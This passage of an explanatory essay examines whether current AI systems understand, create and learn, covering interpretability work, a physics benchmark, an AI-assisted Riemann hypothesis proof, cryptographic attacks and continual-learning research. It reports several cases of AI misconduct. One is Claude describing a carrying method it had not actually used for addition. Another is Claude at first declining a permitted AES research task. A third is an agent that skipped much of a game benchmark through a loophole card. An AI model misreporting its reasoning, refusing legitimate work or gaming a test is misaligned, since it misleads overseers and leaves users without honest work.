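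The newest models in the study date from early 2025, and nobody seems to have published a repeat on models from 2026, so it is unknown whether the exact failure persists. GPT-4o and o3-mini differed sharply at judging their own examples, which suggests that at least some of the failure was a weakness of particular models. More recent evidence comes from physics, where weaker models still misapply formulas that the best ones adapt correctly.

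### Steps inside a language model

An Othello board has 64 squares, so researchers know what to look for inside a network trained on the game. Finding out how a language model reaches an answer is much harder, but researchers have done it in some cases. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Dallas activated a representation of Texas, and Texas together with "capital" led to Austin. When the researchers replaced the representation of Texas with that of California, the answer became Sacramento.

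A model that had only memorised the association between Dallas and Austin wouldn't have reacted that way to an edit of its internals. The reaction shows that this model combined two facts, as a person would.

The same research gives a reason not to rely on a model's own explanations. To add 36 and 59, Claude estimated the rough size of the sum along one path, worked out the last digit along another, and combined the results to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one, which it had not used. The researchers got a satisfying picture of what the model was doing for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

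### Fifty unpublished problems in physics

The best recent evidence on applying knowledge to new cases comes from *TheoPhysEval*, a test published in October 2026 by the physicists Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues. It contains 50 problems collected from specialists in fields from fluid flow to quantum gravity. None of the answers was public when the physicists ran the test. A typical problem changes something important in a calculation from a recent paper, so the paper's answer no longer applies. A leading expert on the subject would need about a day or less to solve it, and other physicists considerably longer.

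The agents could write and run programs. Chandra and colleagues tested each agent once with web search and once without. They graded only the final answers, which were numbers that were hard to guess.

| Agent's model | Correct with web search | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

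Astra's answers cost less than $3 per problem on average. The physicists at first thought it had got several more problems wrong, but when they and the contributors checked, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected these, their answers matched Astra's. This wasn't a direct test of spotting mistakes, because nobody had asked Astra to look for them. But if it were merely reproducing what experts tend to write, we wouldn't expect it to be right where the experts were wrong.

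One problem concerns black holes in four-dimensional spacetime, while the closest published paper deals with five dimensions. With web search, Gemini and GLM took formulas from the paper that hold only in five dimensions and used them unchanged. This repeats the error from the family puzzle at research level, since both applied a method that worked for the original question without accounting for what had changed. Astra and Opus made the changes needed for four dimensions.

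Removing web search made little difference to most scores. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature, including formulas that a person would have to look up. Such retrieval explains only part of the high scores, because an agent still has to recognise which formula applies, adapt it to the new case and carry out a long calculation without a mistake.

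Without web search, Astra wrongly judged two solvable problems to be impossible. With search, it failed only one problem, which every other agent also failed. That problem reverses the format of most problems in the set by giving a curve and asking for an equation that would produce it, and solving it requires stretching the usual meanings of some terms.

By the working definition of understanding, these results are strong evidence that the best agents understand a good deal of theoretical physics. They apply its concepts correctly to unpublished cases, and more reliably than some of the specialists who set the problems. But the evidence covers well-defined calculations, which come late in a physicist's work, after someone has decided what to calculate. Chandra and colleagues say that in their experience agents are not good at making that decision. When a problem proves too hard, a good physicist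 often finds an easier one that is just as interesting, which current agents seldom manage.

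## Whether current systems are creative

Chandra and colleagues say agents seldom manage to find an easier problem that is just as interesting, a task that takes creativity as much as understanding. Results on other creative work are very uneven. In November 2026, a mathematician and an AI model proved a hypothesis that had gone unproven for 167 years. A year earlier, researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, and most of the answers compared it to a river or a weaver.

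### New, surprising and valuable

Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, defined creativity in *Creativity in a nutshell* as the ability to come up with ideas or artefacts that are "new, surprising, and valuable". A random string of letters doesn't meet this definition because it is new but worthless, and neither does the product of two long numbers that nobody has multiplied before, which is new and may be useful but surprises no one.

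An idea may be new only to the person or program that produces it, as the Logic Theorist's theorems were. A language model's training text may already contain such an idea, so the best evidence of creativity comes from ideas that nobody had published.

*Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) describes three forms of creativity. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as a good analogy does. Exploratory creativity finds something new within an existing style or theory. The National Humanities Center's *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010) contrasts noughts and crosses, in which people have made every possible move countless times, with sonnets and fugues, whose possibilities nobody will exhaust. Transformational creativity changes the rules of a style or theory so that people can have ideas that were impossible before.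 Nineteenth-century mathematicians did this when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and found new geometries.

Boden thought AI could model all three, in some cases with impressive results. Whether a computer could "really" be creative seemed to her a philosophical question without a clear answer.

### Lovelace's objection

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate any thing" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

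In 1950, Turing gave several answers to the objection that machines can't originate anything. He argued that a machine that learns may do things its makers never ordered, and that people can't be sure their own original work didn't just grow from what their teachers taught them. He also said that machines often surprised him, because he hadn't worked out everything that followed from his instructions. A critic might credit the surprise to a creative act of Turing's rather than to the machine, but Turing replied that the same would then apply to a surprise from a person or a book.

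In their 1958 paper *The Processes of Creative Thinking*, Newell, Shaw and Simon described creativity as problem solving that involves no special faculty but has some of these features: a new and valuable product, unconventional thinking that changes or rejects accepted ideas, great persistence, and a problem so vague at first that stating it is part of the work. Their list is useful when a person and a machine work together, because one may supply the persistence and the other the unconventional idea.

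### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis of 1859 concerns the zeta function, which starts from the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers, numbers with a real and an imaginary part. The function equals zero at the negative even numbers, which is easy to show. Riemann thought that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2, so that they lie on one line. The zeros determine how far the primes stray from a smooth estimate of how many there are. Up to a million, for example, the estimate is about 78,628 and the true count is 78,498, so the estimate is off by about 130. If the hypothesis holds, the error for any *x* above 2,657 is less than

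√x · ln x / (8π),

which is about 550 for a million.

According to Live Science's *AI's failed attempt to crack the Riemann hypothesis*, Anthropic's Claude tried more than 600 lines of attack on the problem in the summer of 2026 without success, and its operator, Jarred Sumner, then settled for a more modest goal. The resulting paper, *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, names Claude as its author and proves that at least two thirds of the zeros lie on the critical line, up from a record of five twelfths. Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine then confirmed the result by a more intuitive route and went further. On 6 October OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that keeps the zeros a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they can occur.

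Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the full proof on 20 November. It descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 on a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. There the task is to limit the number N of solutions that an equation can have. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that has a zero at every solution, repeated *m* times. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so

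mN ≤ D, and therefore N ≤ D/m.

To make zeros repeat, one uses derivatives, and nobody can differentiate a whole number. The proof therefore needed a substitute for repetition.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge had the idea of combining two very different techniques in a toy version of the problem, and he guided the work to the corresponding situation in the real one. He wrote that this led "us" to consider a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. Claude then suggested using √X lifts for a sum over the numbers up to X, or a thousand lifts for the numbers up to a million. Alpöge wrote that there were dozens of such moments and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

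Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* credits Alpöge with the chain and Claude with its length, but Alpöge's use of "us" leaves unclear who came up with the chain. He admitted in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his summary of them might make no sense.

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has since explained the argument in 15 steps. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, the proof constructs objects that are highly divisible but can't be very large, and the conflict between these properties yields the exponent 1/2. This resembles Stepanov's argument, because high divisibility forces a nonzero whole number to be large much as repeated zeros force a polynomial to have a high degree. For example, a whole number divisible by 2²⁰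 is either zero or at least 1,048,576 in size.

### How people checked it and made it shorter

Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to occur in the others. Lean can't check whether the theorem in the file is the one Riemann meant, so people have to. The Lean and Mathlib communities checked the statement and the proof within a day and certified both as correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of the checkers the communities used come with formal proofs that these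 checkers can't accept a false argument.

Most of the 17 million lines built tools that Lean's library lacked, and only 6.6% made up the final argument. Volunteers could remove about 8% by deleting unused code. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a version of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that Claude wrote all the code while people gave direction and advice. Sernau said they expanded the definitions into one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications and condensed it again, though some parts needed entirely different arguments. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Rubinstein and Andrew Sutherland of MIT checked the compact version and found no errors. Alpöge had meanwhile admitted that his figure of 250,000 pages for a written-out proof was a joke.

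### Which kind of creativity the proof shows

The proof was new and surprising, but mathematicians disagree about its value. Only 35 days earlier, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had suggested 2050 as a possible date for it. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes Tao as saying that mathematicians had learned "almost nothing mathematically" and comparing the work to strip-mining. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University complained that mathematicians want to know why something is true and that the proof doesn't explain this. But James Maynard of Oxford thinks it could rank among the greatest mathematical results once people understand it, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

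These complaints are about how the proof is explained, and some are out of date because Rubinstein's account appeared within days. A proof that settles the most famous question in mathematics is valuable even if it is badly written.

In Boden's terms, the proof is a strong case of combination, because it connects the primes with theta functions and elliptic curves in a way nobody had managed before. It is also exploration on a very large scale. Transformation is harder to establish. Stepanov's method relied on derivatives and the new one doesn't, so a rule did change, but Alpöge chose where to look for the change. A transformation should also let other people do things they couldn't do before, and there is early evidence of that. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced an extension to a wider family of functions, though it rests on three outside theorems that still need checking.

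Lovelace's objection is hard to maintain here, because Alpöge can't have known how to order Claude to carry out steps he didn't yet understand. The proof is better evidence that a model can originate ideas than that it can run a research programme alone, since Alpöge set the goal and much of the strategy.

### A broken signature scheme and ten open problems

Humans did a smaller share of the work in Claude's attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that efficiently finding a certain kind of hidden symmetry in such a lattice would make an attack possible, but they hadn't shown whether one could be found efficiently in HAWK's lattice. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found one. This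 reduced the work needed to recover a key for the smallest version of HAWK from about 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to attack.

The lead researcher was not an expert on lattices and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. The key idea came from two copies of the model working together. One rejected it as infeasible, the other found a way to make it work, and they agreed after exchanging more messages. The search took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. This shows a high degree of exploratory creativity, because reviewers had examined HAWK for two years without noticing the symmetry. *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), from Leiden University, whose staff helped design HAWK, also credits the AI with helping to find the weakness.

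Persistence was more of a problem in Anthropic's other attack, on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Claude at first declined to look for anything new, on the grounds that experts had studied AES so thoroughly. A researcher had to keep telling it not to switch targets or settle for easy results. After three more days, it found what it called a Möbius Bridge, a way of comparing data that removes the need to try 256 possibilities at one stage. Together with other improvements, this made the best earlier attack 200 to 800 times as fast. Newell and colleagues would probably have credited the model with the unconventional idea and the researcher with much of the motivation.

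In August 2026 OpenAI published results on ten problems whose main question, it said, had seen no progress for at least a decade. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credits the arguments entirely to an internal version of OpenAI's Astra model and says they cost roughly $2,000 to find. People worked with the model on the manuscripts, and the model then translated each argument into Lean. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) notes that the Lean files contain no unproven steps.

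One of the ten was the construction of a non-sofic group. A group is a system of operations that can be combined and undone, like the turns of a Rubik's cube. It is sofic if shuffles of finite sets can approximate it as closely as one likes. Nobody had known whether non-sofic groups existed. Another result disproved a conjecture by Alain Connes about when one mathematical object uniquely determines another. Scientific American reports that many experts who read the manuscripts were frustrated by their lack of academic rigour, which matters for scholarship but doesn't make the results less original. The programmer Willison (2026) raised the better question of how many other problems OpenAI had spent money on without solving.

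Solving an open problem doesn't always take much originality. In July Alpöge and Claude disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which was almost 90 years old, by finding a counterexample. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery* quotes the mathematician Andrew Blumberg, who was unimpressed because there are so many polynomials and machines can easily check them. OpenAI's disproof in May of a conjecture by Paul Erdős, about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane, was more creative. Quanta Magazine reports that the disproof used a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem, and that related techniques solved other important problems within days. Boden thought exploration especially valuable when it leads to further ideas, as this disproof did.

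### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

Mathematicians can check whether a proof is right, but in most research, people must judge whether an idea looks promising before spending months on it, and that judgment can be wrong. In 2024, Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford asked 49 specialists in language processing to write research proposals and had an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet write others on the same topics. The 79 reviewers, who didn't know which proposals were which, scored the AI ones higher for novelty, 5.64 against 4.84 on a ten-point scale. But of 4,000 ideas the agent generated on a topic, only about 200 were distinct.

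In a 2025 follow-up, Si and colleagues tested the quality of the ideas by randomly assigning 43 researchers to carry out either a human or an AI proposal. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which new reviewers scored without knowing whether the idea came from a human or an AI. After the projects were completed, scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty and effectiveness. The AI ideas lost their earlier lead, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

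So the first reviewers had partly rewarded the appearance of originality. The model dates from 2024 and is far weaker than current ones, so its exact scores are of little use in judging AI now. But in any study where people only rate ideas on paper, whoever writes the most exciting proposals will still get inflated scores.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested newer models on a task with a clear score, the NanoGPT speedrun. Volunteers compete to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on fixed hardware, and have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR started agents from the March 2026 record and let each spend up to $10,000 over five days. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, which METR considers equal to one or two human contributions. The speedrun's maintainer then reviewed the changes,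 some of which are listed here with METR's estimate of each speed-up.

| Model | Change | Speed-up | Maintainer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Shorten the training schedule and give the last stage a larger share | 0.6–0.8% | Good |
| Opus 4.8 | Keep training past the schedule's end until the target is hit | 0.55% | Reject as brittle |
| GPT-5.5 | Load the training data more efficiently | 0.4% | Good |
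| GPT-5.5 | Stop updating part of the network just before the target | 0.5% | Reject as brittle |
| GPT-5.5 | Stop updating some small parameters for the last 40 steps | 0.1–0.2% | Usable but less general |

The maintainer would have accepted roughly 70% of the ideas but described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, largely different combinations of the same few settings. Human contributors more often changed the network's design or the underlying software in ways that also help with other models. The maintainer's favourite was a data loader that GPT-5.5 found by studying its own timing logs.

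METR also calculated an expenditure horizon, the budget at which people would achieve the same improvement as the agent. If people need about $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement, the horizon was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. The estimate is sensitive to this assumption, and at $10,000 for each 1% the figure for Opus rises to $14,400. But the maintainer's judgement of originality doesn't depend on the estimate, and Epoch AI likewise found in November 2026 that newer models reused existing ideas in its research tasks.

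Originality is hard for people too. METR estimated that an invented change took them about eight times as much work per 1% improvement as a borrowed one. One contributor spent twenty hours on ideas that mostly failed before he found a change that gave a 0.7% improvement. An agent has little reason to use its budget this way if it can improve its score sooner by adjusting an existing setting. The setup may also limit originality. Prime Intellect, which has run similar contests, suspected that agents in its earlier experiments had few new ideas because they concentrated too much on the existing contributions.

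### Better stories that resemble each other

Writers who use AI tend to produce better work that is more like everyone else's. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser showed this in a 2024 study in which about 300 people each wrote a very short story. Some writers could request up to five ideas from GPT-4, and readers rated their stories about 8% more novel than those written without help. The least creative writers gained most. But the stories written with AI were more similar to one another.

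Later work mostly agrees. In 2025 Niklas Holzner and colleagues combined 28 studies with more than 8,000 participants. People working with AI scored about 0.25 standard deviations higher on creative tasks than people working alone, but the variety of their ideas was 0.86 standard deviations lower. AI alone did about as well as people. A study in *Scientific Reports* in January 2026 compared models with 100,000 people on a simpler test, which asks for ten words as different in meaning as possible. Some models beat the average person, but the more creative half of the people had a higher average score than any model.

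Simple arithmetic shows how a good source of ideas can reduce variety. If twenty plots are equally likely, two writers get the same one 5% of the time. Suppose instead that a model suggests its best plot 70% of the time and divides the rest evenly among the other nineteen. Two writers then get the same plot with probability

0.7² + 19 × (0.3/19)² ≈ 0.49.

Each writer may have a better story than before, and a reader who sees only one will find it fresh, but an editor with a hundred submissions will notice that the stories are alike. Changing to another company's model may not help much. In a 2025 study by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, 25 models produced similar images of rivers and weavers, an effect the researchers called an "artificial hivemind". Training by reward probably contributes, because it favours the answers that raters tend to like.

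Pictures show the same tendency. Arend Hintze and colleagues (2025) connected an image generator to a program that describes images, so that each description became the next prompt. They ran this loop 700 times from varied starting points, and after 100 rounds the runs had converged on just twelve kinds of picture, such as lighthouses in storms and grand interiors. An artist using these tools would choose among the pictures along the way, but no one did so in this experiment.

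AI writing doesn't have to be bland. In another 2025 study, Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues compared imitations of fifty acclaimed authors by trained writers and AI models. Expert readers strongly preferred the human versions when the models worked from a prompt with instructions and examples. After the researchers trained a model further on an author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI versions for both stylistic match and writing quality. This is exploratory creativity within an existing style, and the researchers didn't test whether a model could invent a new one.

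### Whether automatic checking explains the pattern

One explanation for this unevenness is that AI is most creative where a computer can check the results. Developers can then train models by reward on a huge number of problems, and a model can afford bad ideas as long as something catches them. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, the chance that at least one of 5,000 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

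A system that produces one good idea among 5,000 is nearly as useful as one that is always right, provided a reliable checker can pick out the good idea. Otherwise, a person has to find it. Terence Tao has said that AI has made generating ideas almost effortless and that the difficulty is now in verifying them (The Decoder, *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*).

Much of the evidence fits the view that current systems do better when their output can be checked. Lean can check a proof, and anyone can test the HAWK attack by trying to recover a key. Results are weaker or more alike when no program can judge the output, as with whether a story is moving or a research proposal is worth a hundred hours of work.

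The NanoGPT speedrun doesn't fit the explanation, since every attempt is timed and the agents still mostly adjusted existing settings. A quick score may even encourage that, because small adjustments can improve it immediately. A proof gives no such partial credit, so a model gains nothing by adjusting what already exists. The AES attack is an exception of the opposite kind. Claude could test parts of its idea by computer, but the full attack is far too slow to run, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. OpenAI's ten results also fit the explanation poorly, because the model wrote the Lean versions after it had found the arguments. Automatic checks may have mattered in its training, but Lean didn't guide it to those solutions.

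Checking also takes longer for some ideas than for others. Patel points out in *Terence Tao*, his interview with the mathematician, that Copernicus's model of the solar system, with its circular orbits, predicted the planets' positions less accurately than the old Earth-centred one. A program that scored theories by their predictions would have rejected it. Astronomers needed decades to see that it was the better idea, and many transformational ideas probably look worse than their rivals at first. If AI became creative in mathematics because ideas there can be checked quickly, it should improve most slowly at transformational creativity.

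The same difficulty applies to choosing problems, since Lean can be used to confirm that a conjecture is true but not to judge whether it was worth posing. Riemann, Erdős and Connes supplied the conjectures, and cryptographers supplied HAWK.

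## Whether current systems learn as people do

People use the word "learning" for several processes, and current systems are much better at some of them than at others. Claude Mythos Preview, which found the hidden symmetry in HAWK, had acquired its parameters by learning, and it built on its own earlier results during the search. But the search did not change those parameters. A cryptographer who spent 60 hours finding the symmetry would know more about lattices afterwards and would probably find the next one sooner.

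### What changes and what lasts

Most of a language model's knowledge comes from gradient descent, the gradual adjustment of its parameters during training. If θ stands for all the parameters and L for the prediction error, each step is

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ).

The gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the error rises fastest, so the training software moves the parameters the opposite way. The small number η sets the size of the step. The changes last until later training overwrites them.

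Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, usually also changes the parameters by gradient steps, but the system has to try something first. Suppose a model writes four versions of a program and only one passes its tests. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average is 0.25. Training then makes the successful version more likely in proportion to 0.75, its distance above the average, and each of the others less likely in proportion to 0.25, their distance below it. A model can learn methods this way that no person has written down.

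In-context learning does not change a model's parameters. As the network processes a prompt, it computes lists of numbers for each token, and the software keeps them in temporary memory for processing later tokens. When the software clears that memory, the model loses whatever it learned from the prompt.

Continual learning after release would make such gains permanent by changing either the parameters or some lasting store outside them. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) compares a model without continual learning to a person with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but can't form new ones. The comparison slightly understates the models' limitation, because practice can improve the skills of a person with this condition but doesn't improve a released model's parameters. Henry Molaison, the best-known patient with the condition, got better over three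 days at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, though he didn't remember having done it before.

### Samuel's checkers program and Turing's child machine

Samuel's checkers program improved with use. It stored positions from its games along with their scores, and it corrected its scoring formula. After scoring a position, it searched several moves ahead and scored the positions it could reach. If the search gave a different result, the program adjusted the formula to bring the original score closer to that result. Samuel reported in 1959 that eight to ten hours of play were enough for a program to play better than the person who wrote it. But the formula used only 16 features at a time, from a list of 38 that Samuel had supplied, and what the program learned was useful only in checkers.

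Turing's child machine of 1950 was more ambitious. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". A teacher would fill the sheets using rewards and punishments, but Turing warned that these would not be enough on their own. A pupil who had to discover a poem by guessing, and was hit for every wrong guess, would take many blows before learning it.

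His warning also applies to language models. A pass or fail at the end of a long task gives at most one bit of information, whereas training on text provides a correction at every token. That is probably one reason developers train on text first and add rewards later.

### How new learning erases old skills

A network stores many skills in the same parameters, so training it on something new can ruin what it could do before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. *CLaaS* (2026) traces the observation to a 1989 paper by Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen, whose network learned to add one to a number and lost that ability when it learned to add two.

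Two parameters are enough to show how it happens. Suppose a program predicts the price of a café order as

price = a × coffees + b × cakes,

and starts with both parameters at zero. Its first task consists of orders for one coffee, which cost €2, so training ends with a = 2 and b = 0. The second task consists of orders for one coffee and one cake, which cost €5. The program predicts €2, which is €3 too low. Both parameters affect the prediction equally, so training raises each by 1.5, to a = 3.5 and b = 1.5. It now gets the new orders right, but it thinks a coffee on its own costs €3.50. The values a = 2 and b = 3 would suit both tasks, but nothing in the second task favours them over any other pair that adds up to 5.

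DeepMind researchers published a remedy in 2017 called elastic weight consolidation. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes it as one of the best-known ways of limiting how far important parameters can shift. While the network trains on a new task B, the software minimises

L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

L_B is the error on the new task, and θᵢ* is the value parameter i had after training on the old task. Fᵢ estimates how strongly the old answers depended on that parameter, and λ sets how much weight the old task gets. In the café, the old answers depended only on a, so F is 1 for a and 0 for b. The penalty pulls a back to 2 and leaves b free to rise to 3, so the program gets both kinds of order right.

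The penalties work less well in real networks, where many parameters matter a little for many tasks. As tasks accumulate, the penalties leave less room for new learning. Another remedy is replay, which mixes old examples with the new ones. A few orders for a single coffee in the second batch would also have led to the right prices. But people who retrain a language model often don't have the original data. *CLaaS* also cites evidence that larger models forget more.

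Some of this loss may be easier to prevent than it seemed. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, froze different parts of language models during further training and found that forgetting was concentrated in the parameters that control the output of tokens rare in the new text. In models of up to 12 billion parameters, a one-line change to the training software removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting wherever training was stable, without hurting the new learning. Together with replay, it removed 80% in a model learning from Korean text. That is a good result for one round of training, but small losses would still add up over hundreds of rounds.

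### Why companies use notes and long prompts

*DYNA* (2026) points out that a model whose parameters never change can't suffer catastrophic forgetting. Companies mostly avoid the problem by not changing a model's parameters after release. Instead, their software puts the whole history of a job into a long prompt, retrieves relevant documents from a database or lets the model keep notes.

Developers have other reasons to keep a model's parameters fixed. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, notes that if every conversation changed a model, malicious users could easily train it to be racist. Gabe Goodhart of IBM says that people trust a static model because what worked yesterday should work today. A company can also read, correct or delete a note, which is much harder to do with a fact spread over billions of parameters.

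Keeping notes helps a model only if the notes are good. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which two models played the video game Pokémon Red for about ten thousand steps each. The older one, Sonnet 3.7, wrote nearly a million characters of notes in 413 files and won one badge. It recorded things that soon went out of date, and at one point spent 17 steps creating and deleting files without making a move. Fable 5 wrote about 43,000 characters in ten files and won four badges. It mostly recorded what the screen wouldn't show again, such as strategies it had tried.

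Anthropic also tested what it calls dreaming, in which a model reviews its notes between sessions. While playing a game, Claude had wrongly noted that a building was on the east side of a mountain instead of the west, so it treated the mountain as already crossed whenever it left the building. It fell off the same ledge three times. In a dreaming session, it compared its notes with the full game log and corrected the mistake, then crossed the mountain in just under two thousand steps. OpenAI has taken a related approach in its coding agent, Codex, by letting GPT-6 Astra keep notes and search the full text of its earlier work, because repeated summaries tended to lose details such as why a fix had failed.

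### How much agents gained from practice in 2026

To measure learning of this kind, researchers have to separate it from what a model could already do. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) gave agents sequences of related problems in six fields. In one sequence, an agent answered 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic column names, where prices were in cents for electronics and in dollars for other products. It could make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scored higher the fewer it used. An agent that worked out the database's conventions early could use fewer queries later, though the researchers changed some of the conventions halfway through.

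Asawa and colleagues ran each system both with and without access to its earlier experience and calculated

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

Gain is the share of the possible improvement that a system achieves through experience. A system that scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1, has a gain of 0.15/0.60 = 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its complete history in the prompt, gained 25.4%. The same model gained 18.2% when it had to rely on a notepad, and ACE, a dedicated memory system that cost more to run than any other, gained 8.6%. Agents often kept a false belief they had formed early, even when the feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

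Those models date from the spring, and newer ones learn more from practice. In July, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported that models did not improve when they played Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based game with 21 objectives, up to 30 times in a row. By October, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and other leading models gained two or three. Since GPT-6 Astra came out in September, leading models have scored above the median human on average, and a few runs have matched the best players.

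Astra's first results were even higher, because it had found a card that let it skip much of the game. Epoch AI then banned the card, although its best human player had used it too. A playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours, so ten playthroughs amount to a working week or less. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether an agent would still be improving after a year in a job.

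### Writing experience into the parameters

Other researchers want models to store what they learn during use in their parameters. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) proposed treating a network as a set of parts that learn at different rates. Behrouz and colleagues (2026) add a "sleep" phase, in which the model takes in little or no new information. The software activates unused parameters and trains them to reproduce what the faster parts have recently learned, so the new knowledge doesn't overwrite the old. The model then generates its own practice material and trains on it. *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (Lee, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar mechanism.

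The early results are promising. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* reports that a model with the sleep phase learned to translate several unfamiliar languages one after another and forgot almost nothing of the earlier ones, while standard further training caused forgetting. But the researchers tested mathematical reasoning on a model of 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. People also set the training rules, so the model doesn't decide for itself how to learn.

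Models learn new facts more easily than new skills, but they don't always learn even facts reliably. Inc. Russia describes Synapse, a method from Georgia Tech that turns news into training articles and questions. The researchers tested it on invented events from 2030 to 2035, which no model could have seen. Llama 3.1 trained with Synapse answered 74% of questions correctly, compared with 63% for one of the best alternatives. For exact figures, such as the wind speed of a fictional hurricane, looking them up in a database still worked better.

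In November 2026, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Liu, 2026) described a 27-billion-parameter model that edited some of its own parameters without gradient descent. The model examined its graded answers to mathematics problems, selected parameters that might be causing its errors, and tested changes to them. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But every session started from the original parameters, so the gains did not build on each other, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). Five of the eight sessions ended without an edit.

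The Rio Times also quotes Turing, who said in 1947 that letting a machine alter its own instructions provides a mechanism for learning, "but this of course does not get us very far." These experiments go further than he could, but none followed a leading model through months of varied work to see whether its improvements accumulated and it kept its older skills.

### A child's hundred million words

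People also seem to learn from much less material. A child hears something like 100 million words by early adolescence. Meta disclosed in 2024 that it had trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, and

15,000,000,000,000 / 100,000,000 = 150,000.

A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so the factor is closer to 110,000 in words. The difference is enormous either way, but there are good reasons to doubt that it measures how well each learns.

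Turing remarked that an adult mind comes from its initial state at birth, its education and its other experience. Counting words leaves out most of the initial state and the other experience. Evolution shaped the human brain over hundreds of millions of years, while a network starts with random parameters, so one could compare training with evolution and childhood together. But the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, much of it unrelated to the brain, so evolution can't have stored an encyclopaedia's worth of knowledge there. It may have supplied good expectations about objects and people, and a good way to learn. A machine would need another source for these to learn from as few words as a child does.

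Children also see, hear and touch things. The computer scientist Yann LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second and that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours. That makes

16,000 × 3,600 × 2 MB ≈ 115 million MB,

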